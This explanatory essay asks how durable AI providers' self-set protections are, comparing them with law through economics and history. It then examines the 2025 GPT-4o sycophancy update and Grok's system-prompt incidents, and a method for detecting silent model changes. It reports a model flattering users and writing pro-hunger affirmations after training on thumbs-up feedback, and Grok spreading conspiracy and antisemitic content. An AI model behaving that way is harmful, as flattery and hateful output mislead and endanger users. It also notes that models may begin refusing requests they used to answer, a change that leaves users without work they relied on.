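# Can AI Companies' Own Protections Last as Long as Legal Ones? Company-Set AI Behavior Compared with Statute, Contract and Constitution

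## Two kinds of protection, and what makes a promise hard to break

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems largely decide how those systems treat users. A company can train a model to send a suicidal user to a helpline, or instruct it never to pose as a doctor, and often no law requires either. Other protections come from statutes, contracts and constitutions, which the company doesn't control alone. Users usually can't tell the two kinds apart. The difference matters when the company's incentives change, for example because a rival releases a less protective product or a new owner wants more revenue, since the company can drop protections it set itself without anyone else's agreement.

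A *provider* is the company that trains or runs an AI model and controls what users get. *Provider-set behavior* is how a model acts because its provider trained, instructed or filtered it that way, with no law requiring it. Such behavior can protect users better than a legal protection does, so the useful comparison is how hard each one is to undo, and for whom.

### Where a protection can sit

A company can set protections most deeply in training, which determines the *model weights*, the numbers that, with the software that runs them, determine a model's output. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's message. Filters are separate programs that screen what goes in or comes out. Companies also set protections in documents. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, a published specification describes how the provider wants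 its model to behave, and a *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards.

Regulations, statutes, contracts and constitutions are outside the company's sole control. So is the company's own charter, which directors usually can't rewrite without a shareholder vote. Some AI developers are *public benefit corporations*, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

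| Where the protection sits | Who can change it | Roughly how fast |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider, often a single team | Minutes |
| Filters | The provider | Hours or days |
| Training | The provider | Days to months |
| Usage policy or specification | The provider, sometimes after giving notice | A day for the text; the model may lag behind it |
| Contract | Both parties together, or one that breaches or lets it lapse | Days to years |
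| Company charter | Directors and shareholders, sometimes with a regulator's consent | Weeks to months |
| Regulation | The agency, within its statute and subject to the courts | Months to years |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's signature | Months to years, now and then days |
| Constitution | Supermajorities, often with a referendum or the consent of states | Usually years |

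These times vary a good deal by country. The lower rows are slow mostly because of *entrenchment*, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, for instance by requiring a supermajority or another body's consent. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states.

A legislature also has to repeal a law in public, whereas a provider can often make a *silent change*, which is a change to a model or policy that it doesn't announce to the people it affects. Software usually reaches a hosted model by sending requests to an address called an *endpoint*. Customers see only the answers that come back, even if the endpoint is version-pinned, meaning that it should keep serving the same model. An *open-weight model* is the exception, because anyone may download its weights and run them, and the provider can't change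 copies that people already hold.

Laws can also lose their effect without being repealed, so the protections at the bottom of the table are not automatically safe. Under *preemption*, law from a higher level of government displaces law from a lower one, as US federal law can displace state law. Under *non-enforcement*, a law stays in force but officials don't apply it, by choice or for lack of staff and money.

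### Why an honest promise can go bad

People can break promises they made sincerely. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one of the two papers behind their 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, showed this for governments. Their plainest example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people knew the government would never put up dams and levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But everyone can see that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the reasonable thing to do, so people build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it.

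The name for this is *time inconsistency*. A plan that is best on the day someone makes it stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nobody's goals have changed and nothing unexpected has happened. In the two-period version, S is an agreed measure of how well things go, π₁ and π₂ are the policies in each period, and x₁ and x₂ are what people do. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as π₁. A policymaker who arrives in period two, with x₁ already in the past, picks the π₂ that satisfies

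∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

where X₁ and X₂ are the functions that turn policies into people's decisions. The plan that was best from the start has an extra term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

That term measures how tomorrow's policy affects people's behavior today. By tomorrow that behavior has already happened, so a sensible policymaker ignores the term.

The same problem can arise with a chatbot. If a provider promises to keep conversations out of advertising, people may confide in the chatbot because of it. The promise benefits the provider while users are still deciding what to say, but once the transcripts exist, the provider's best decision may be to use them. In one respect this is worse than the flood plain. Kydland and Prescott found the problem even when they assumed a policymaker who wants exactly what the public wants, and a company also has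 to consider its shareholders' interests.

AI companies can behave well without a law, but their freedom to do so gives users no reason to believe beforehand that the good behavior will outlast the temptation to abandon it. Economists were slow to recognize the same problem in monetary policy. Until 1977, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts, the argument for fixed rules could be answered by saying that a central bank free to choose could always choose whatever the rule would have required. AI companies can answer a proposed law in a similar way, by saying that they can behave well without it.

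### Binding oneself, and binding others

The remedy is to give up options, which sounds perverse. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "not a cent more" won't persuade the seller. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can verify the bet and must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

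Schelling also noted the weakness. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract binds only as long as the people who could waive it don't want to. This matters for AI contracts because the person a clause protects is often not one of the parties who could agree to drop it.

Promises need a slightly different device, such as the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody lends to a firm that no court can reach, so Schelling argues that the right to be sued amounts to the power to make a promise. Without a court, a company can pledge its reputation, but that works only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether the company kept it. Where performance isn't directly visible, the parties have to tie the deal to something that is.

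The voluntary pledges that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onward show why it matters that outsiders can check a promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that no public evidence was found, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But nobody had set up any monitoring, and the wording was often too vague to test. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a company had kept or abandoned a pledge, so breaking one was unlikely to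 damage its reputation.

Writers on this subject nearly always cite Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering to his death and had his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one shouting to be let go. The same problem arises when a company's new management reverses the old management's orders. Employees are then in the crew's position, and they generally take instructions from whoever is in charge now.

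Jon Elster, the philosopher who did most to popularize the Ulysses comparison, later had doubts about applying it to politics. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) quotes a historian friend's remark that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." He calls that too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The same caution applies to company rules, since a firm that asks for an industry-wide standard may mostly want to restrict its competitors.

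### Kings who could not borrow

England after 1688 is the best-known historical case of a powerful party's promises becoming believable. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, start from the observation that a rule has different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when he can't. A ruler can earn trust by behaving well for a long time or by accepting constraints that prevent him from behaving badly. North and Weingast think good behavior alone has seldom worked, because sooner or later a war comes along, and a king fighting for survival cares much less about his future credit.

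The Stuart kings' promises were easy to break. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. Interest then stopped for several years, the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624, and the lenders got their money back in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to sell only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. There were formal rules, including a 1624 statute against using patents to grant monopolies in settled trades, but the Crown got around them more easily because it could steer disputes to its own courts and dismiss judges who ruled against it.

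After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent to the government. He could also no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, so its threat to remove another was believable. In return, it gave the Crown enough tax revenue to make breaking its promises less tempting. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 percent interest on long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of that decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s.

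This evidence comes from one country, which was at war and whose economy was growing anyway. The 14 percent rate is also well within the 6 to 30 percent that the Crown had been paying on small short-term loans before the Revolution. Lenders supplied much more money immediately, but they charged low rates only after watching the new arrangement hold for years. This fits North and Weingast's view that institutions supplement reputation by keeping commitments in place when reputation alone would fail.

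### Why paper binds anybody

Giving the veto to Parliament does not explain why Parliament keeps its word. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks the same question about written constitutions: why would a popular president with a majority behind him obey an old document? The usual answer is courts, but judges have no army, so this doesn't explain why people with money and guns listen to them. James Madison worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" and trusted instead to arrangements that put decisions in the hands of people who would want the right outcome.

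Levinson argues that this strategy depends on two conditions. The people with the power to decide must have interests that match the rule, and the arrangement that gives them that power must itself be hard to undo. Either condition can fail. On the first, he doubts that North and Weingast explained why Parliament would go on protecting creditors, and he cites later work tying Britain's credibility to which coalition held Parliament. On the second, the outgoing Federalists tried to keep power through the judiciary in 1801, but Jefferson's Republicans repealed the act they had used and began impeaching the judges.

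Levinson gives several reasons why some rules last. People may value having a settled rule, even one they dislike, because reopening it would mean a fight. Parties that expect to lose power one day have a reason to protect the limits on whoever holds it. Groups invest in learning to work a system and then don't want to start again. A policy can also create its own defenders, as the US tax break for mortgage interest created millions of homeowners who would be angry to lose it. Habit also helps rules last. Chafetz replies that this account relies too heavily on interests, and that some officials obey because they feel a moral obligation to.

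A system prompt has almost none of these supports. Users don't know its text, so they can't organize around it, and no rival institution draws its authority from it. A provider's staff may feel morally committed to a protection, and in some firms that commitment is probably its strongest support, but staff leave. A feature that thousands of paying businesses have built on is harder to remove.

### The case for leaving rules revisable

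A protection that is harder to change isn't necessarily better, because its mistakes are also harder to correct. Suppose a legislature required chatbots to end any conversation that mentions suicide, and researchers then found that a calm reply and a crisis line number did more good. A provider following its own policy could switch the same week, but one bound by the statute would have to continue the worse practice until the legislature amended the law.

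Milton Friedman's proposal that the money supply grow by a set percentage every year, regardless of events, is a concrete example of the problem. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, such a rule probably supplies too much or too little cash at any given moment, and the economy has to keep adjusting to a disturbance that the rule itself caused.

The risk is larger for AI because so little about it is settled. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, cites US environmental review law as a warning, because full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. Voluntary rules let companies find out what works before anyone makes it compulsory, as airlines did before aviation regulators existed. These rules can also gain some legal force without a new statute, since courts deciding whether a firm was negligent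 look at what similar firms normally do. But companies can withdraw them. Wildeford notes that Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, then removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He allows that the change may have been justified, but Google could have made it for any reason, and nobody had the power to refuse.

Levinson notes that parties and interest groups also like to entrench their own preferences against future majorities, and that some arrangements last by accident and benefit nobody.

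Kydland and Prescott's compromise still looks sensible. They wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see a departure from them, and a slow process for changing them outside emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass new rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay still allows mistakes to be corrected, but it mainly stops whoever makes a change from benefiting from it right away.

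### What it costs to get out

A *credible commitment* is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would cost the promiser more than it gains. The *exit cost* is what a company pays to escape a protection by its cheapest route, whether that means revising it, breaching it or getting it repealed. For breach or revision, a simple formula will do as an illustration:

**Exit cost = k + p(r + qF)**

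Here k is the cost of making the change, p the chance that anyone notices, r the loss of reputation if they do, q the chance of a penalty once someone has noticed, and F the size of the penalty. The numbers below are invented. Suppose dropping a protection would earn a company 40 units.

| Protection | k | p | r | q | F | Exit cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior the provider can update silently | 1 | 0.3 | 50 | – | 0 | 16 | Goes |
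| Closely watched public promise | 1 | 1 | 50 | – | 0 | 51 | Stays |
| Enforced statute | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 | 300 | 86 | Stays |
| Same statute, barely enforced | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 300 | 33.5 | Broken |

The watched promise holds up better than the neglected statute, even though it has no law behind it. Outsiders would have to catch about 78 percent of changes for the silently updated behavior to hold at the same r. The statute works until the chance that a company already caught will be penalized drops to around 9 percent.

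The formula also reproduces North and Weingast's point about wars. If a company is close to running out of money and cares half as much about its future reputation, r falls to 25. It would then lose 26 by breaking the watched promise, so it breaks the promise, but it would still lose 73.5 by breaking the enforced statute.

Firms can also lobby to repeal a law. If a lobbying campaign costs 200 and succeeds half the time, each success costs 400 on average. That is too much for one firm that stands to gain 40, but split among 20 such firms it comes to 20 each. An industry can therefore get rid of a law that none of its members would dare to break. If organized opponents cut the chance of success to one in five, the average cost rises to 1,000, or 50 per firm, and repeal is no longer worth it. The firms also have to agree to share the cost, when each would rather let the others pay.

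Real companies don't know their own p, and r depends heavily on the excuse; a change that a company announces and explains well may cost it very little. The model also has no room for a chief executive who simply won't do it. Still, it points to what one needs to find out about any actual protection, wherever it sits:

1. Who can reverse it? The answer may be one team at one company, or several bodies that would all have to agree.
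2. How fast? A change that takes minutes leaves nobody time to argue or to move elsewhere.
3. Who would notice? Users rarely can by themselves, so it matters whether researchers, journalists or regulators are looking.
4. Who can object, and with what? A complaint on social media and a lawsuit are both objections, but only a lawsuit can end in a court order.
5. What does reversal cost, by the cheapest route available? For a statute that route may be repeal or an enforcement agency with no staff, and a large fine on paper won't reveal either.

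## Behavior changed by an update: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

A company-set protection can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it endorsed harmful ideas. In February, May and July of that year, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, gave slanted or hateful answers after its instructions changed. Both companies published explanations, so the dates and causes are fairly clear, though outsiders mostly have to trust the companies about the causes.

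### Five days of flattery

The fullest account of the GPT-4o episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the rollout. To update a chat model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes its own answers to many prompts. OpenAI grades them with scoring systems called reward signals and trains the model further to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The mix of signals largely determines how the model behaves.

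The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

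The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests before launch, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No required test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published specification, the *Model Spec*, explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because trial users had reacted well, and it later described this as the wrong call. The trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured user approval, much the same thing that had helped cause the problem.

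OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. The entry gave no sign that the model now flattered people. Users found out by using it, and over the weekend many complained that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In an exchange that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

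OpenAI edited the system prompt late Sunday night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, while 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI made its first promises on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test updates before launch, and offer a choice of default personalities. Its longer account of May 2 made promises that were easier to check. OpenAI would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results looked good, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

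### What protest could do for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from each ChatGPT account as it received the new one. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that called the change a bait-and-switch and credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would come back for subscribers. By August 12 it was again a standard option on every paid plan, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. The reversal covered only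 subscribers, whose plans started at $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

Subscribers kept GPT-4o for six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice. The company later gave users of two other old models 30 and 90 days. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it didn't specify which users it was counting. Including free users, who couldn't choose the model, would have made the share look smaller, and even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's audience could be several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept GPT-4o inside their customized chatbots until April 3, and software developers could go on using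 it through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' programs to its models.

The protest delayed the removal, and OpenAI says it also shaped the warmer personality of later models. But it didn't give anyone a right to keep GPT-4o, or even a fixed notice period.

It's debatable whether keeping GPT-4o protected anyone. A few days before the August launch, OpenAI had admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison relays professor Casey Fiesler's point that a chatbot should be more careful with people who lean on it for life advice, but that suddenly taking away something they rely on can hurt them too. Users helped push the April update toward flattery by clicking on answers they liked, and OpenAI then withdrew it when they complained. User pressure makes a company respond to what people want at the moment, which often differs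 from what would protect them.

### Grok's instructions, changed three times

In February 2025, users on X asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. The output included an instruction to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to the PolitiFact review *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had played no part.

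The second change came in the early hours of May 14. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to questions about baseball, pets and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and restored the earlier text. The person who made the edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

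The worst incident came on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI this time blamed a change to code feeding into Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, saying it had accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

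xAI's promise to publish prompts was two months old by then, so July tested it. The published text did contain a suspicious line, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and Willison at first guessed that this line was a main cause. xAI then named different lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this wording appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Anyone relying on the GitHub page had been reading an incomplete record, and a careful reader had drawn what xAI said was the wrong conclusion from it.

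It's reasonable to doubt how much the instructions explain. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety in general. Musk partly agreed, saying in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model.

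### Prompts, fine-tuning and whole models

These incidents involved three technically different kinds of change, and outsiders have very different chances of tracing each one.

Changing a system prompt means editing a text file. The weights stay the same, but the model gives the new text priority over what the user types. The edit can take effect instantly (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*), and it normally reaches only the product that uses that prompt. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, anyone who has both versions can see exactly what changed. But the July failure showed that software may assemble the full instructions from several places, so the file a company publishes may be only part of them.

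A fine-tuning update alters the weights through the further training described above. The company has to collect data, train, test and then move its traffic to the new version. That last step took OpenAI two days in April. The new behavior reaches everyone who uses that version, but developers can avoid it by using a dated version that the provider leaves unchanged. The update changes a huge set of numbers slightly, so there is no sentence to find afterwards that explains the new behavior. Even OpenAI could offer only an "early assessment" of which of its combined changes had caused the flattery.

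Training a replacement model takes months, but switching to it only requires sending users' requests to the new model. Everyone can see the switch because the name changes. But all of the model's behavior changes at once, and nobody can list every difference. The switch can also be easy to undo for a while. GPT-4o was still running for API customers in August 2025, which is probably how OpenAI could restore it to ChatGPT within days.

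| Change | Time needed | Who gets it | What outsiders can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minutes | Users of one product | The exact words, if published in full or extracted by users |
| Fine-tuning update | Days to months to prepare, about a day or two to roll out | Everyone on that version | Only differences in the answers |
| New model | Months to train, as little as a day to switch | Everyone moved to it | That a change happened, but not every behavior affected |

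Different changes can produce similar answers, which makes it hard to assign blame. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Retraining could explain this, as The Decoder suggests, but so could different search results or ordinary variation between answers. When someone asked for openness about controls beyond the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

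### Who could reverse it, and what it cost

If xAI's account of the February and May incidents is right, a single employee could change Grok's instructions, and the company had evidently not fixed this after February. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update went through several kinds of review, but all the reviewers worked for OpenAI. Users had no time to object before the fastest of these changes took effect.

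Users noticed each change within a day or two, except perhaps the one in February, when the altered instruction affected a narrow set of questions and came to light because people asked to see Grok's reasoning. That is a good detection record, but the changes were glaring. Users would be less likely to notice a subtler change, such as a model becoming slightly less willing to suggest seeing a doctor.

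The companies reversed the updates because of complaints, bad press and the threat of canceled subscriptions. No outside body had to approve the updates, and none ordered their reversal. The companies also seem to have lost little. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI apologized in April and 700 million when GPT-5 came out in August. It might have grown faster without the scandal, but in the exit-cost formula the loss of reputation r looks small, even though the chance of detection p was close to 1.

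A statute would not obviously work better for this kind of problem, because even an unusually quick legislature would still have been drafting a bill when the companies made their fixes. OpenAI softened GPT-4o's flattery with a prompt edit within three days of finishing the rollout, and removed it within five days of starting the rollout. xAI ended the July episode in 16 hours. After users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, xAI added an instruction against copying his views by July 15, less than a week after the model's release. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because its automated monitoring had picked up more flagged content.

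A law guaranteeing continued access to a model, which some of GPT-4o's defenders might have welcomed, would have preserved its weaknesses too.

The companies fixed these problems quickly because they wanted to. GPT-4o's flattery embarrassed OpenAI, Grok's praise for Hitler embarrassed xAI, and both companies said the changes went against their intentions. If a provider deliberately makes a chatbot less protective because that earns more money, its ability to change the chatbot in minutes does not help users.

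### What the companies publish now

OpenAI keeps the most varied records. Its release notes list new models, retirements and many small changes in tone, including an edit to a system prompt in January 2026. The entry for that edit describes the intended effect but doesn't give the text. The company has mostly done what it promised in May 2025, with lapses. On January 10, 2026, it shortened the time one of its models spent thinking before answering, and accidentally shortened a longer setting too. The release note covering this is dated February 4, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake.

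OpenAI also publishes a change log for the *Model Spec*. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company argues there that published rules constrain it because any change must be explicit. Changes to the rules are explicit, but the model can still depart from them, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a clear example, since the *Spec* discouraged flattery the whole time. OpenAI also promises in the *Spec* never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, which is roughly what happened to Grok in February 2025. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if the company published the messages.

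OpenAI was still working to reduce flattery in late 2026. An October 29 entry in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, describes an update to make GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. On the same day, OpenAI reorganized the *Model Spec* around five values, adjusted some default behaviors and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

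Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the system prompts of its chat apps and promised in 2024 to log changes to them. Willison wrote in April 2026 that it was the only major AI lab to do so for its chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024, and in August he was still quoting newly published text. Outsiders can use the archive to detect substantive policy changes. Neumann and colleagues, for example, used the published prompts to show that within months Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions of it. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that the published text didn't cover the API as of July 2025. At that time the text also left out descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

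xAI's page on GitHub still listed a public collection of Grok's prompts in xAI's October 2025 version. Willison's remark about Anthropic the following April leaves xAI out without explaining why. After the July incident he had urged the company to make the collection update automatically whenever the live prompt changed, because updating it by hand clearly wasn't working.

Companies have decent reasons to keep some instructions private, since attackers can use them to find ways around safety measures. Still, most of the 109 people Neumann and colleagues surveyed wanted to know about system prompts and have some control over them. Even a complete prompt archive would miss a fine-tuning update like the one in April 2025. Outsiders can detect such updates on their own only by sending a model the same questions repeatedly and testing statistically whether the answers have changed.

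## Catching unannounced changes: 189 model endpoints monitored by outsiders

Some changes to a model are obvious without statistics, as when Grok called itself MechaHitler, but most are much smaller. A provider may retrain the model slightly, reword the system prompt, or store the weights with less precision to save money (quantization), and the answers will look much the same. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers also update safety policies behind an unchanged endpoint, and customers may then find the model refusing requests it used to answer.

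A version-pinned endpoint should rule out unannounced changes. Developers build products on it, researchers rely on it so that others can repeat their experiments, and regulators may assess a model once and assume the endpoint still serves it. But a promise not to change a model does little for any of them if nobody can tell when the provider breaks it. In the exit-cost formula, p, the chance that anyone notices, would then be close to zero.

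### Telling a change from noise

A chat model normally picks each piece of its answer at random from a set of weighted candidates, so its answers to the same question can differ even if nobody has changed the model. Comparing two answers given a month apart therefore doesn't show whether the model has changed. A tester has to collect a batch of answers at each date and check whether both batches could have come from the same probability distribution.

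In an early comparison in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks and found large changes on several of them, some for the better and some for the worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that they also asked the same version twice and got different answers 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in the other. OpenAI had labeled the March and June models as different versions, so the 2023 study didn't show that anybody had altered a pinned model.

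Repeating such tests often enough to catch an unannounced change is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheaper method, model equality testing, sends 25 prompts, collects answers of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and measures how much two batches of answers differ.

### One letter in, one token out

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. These values are close to the model's actual odds, whereas the chosen token is only one random draw.

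Even these numbers wobble between identical requests, because a server processes requests in changing batches and on different chips, which affects the rounding. The method deals with this by averaging:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times. Do the same at a later date.
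3. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest log probability in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each batch.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average those differences over all tokens.

The result is the test statistic:

**S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|**

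Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the earlier and later batches. In an example with invented numbers, a tester sends "x" four times on Monday and four on Tuesday, and only two candidate tokens come back.

| Request | "Hello" | "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.48 | −1.25 |
| Monday 2 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday 3 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday 4 | −0.52 | −1.15 |
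| **Monday average** | **−0.50** | **−1.20** |
| Tuesday 1 | −0.68 | −0.95 |
| Tuesday 2 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Tuesday 3 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Tuesday 4 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| **Tuesday average** | **−0.70** | **−0.90** |

The averages differ by 0.20 for "Hello" and 0.30 for "It", so S = 0.25. To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester runs a permutation test. If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are meaningless, and shuffling them should often give an S just as large. Swapping the first Monday row with the first Tuesday row gives only 0.125. There are 70 ways to divide eight requests into two groups of four, and only the real division and the same division with its labels swapped reach 0.25. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a tester using the usual 5 percent threshold would conclude that the endpoint changed.

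### How sensitive the test is

To measure sensitivity to known changes, Chauvin and colleagues took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The changes ranged from drastic to tiny, and the lightest fine-tuning used a single training example.

Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The costs are calculated for one round of samples per hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

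| Method | AUC | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The error ranges for the top two methods overlap, so the algebra quiz may detect changes nearly as well, though it costs over 2,000 times as much. The new method could detect the deletion of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing became reliable only when half were gone. All the methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does. After one training step, a LoRA update to one of the models was about 3,000 times smaller than an ordinary one.

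### Thirty-seven suspected changes

At that price, the researchers could monitor real services. They queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

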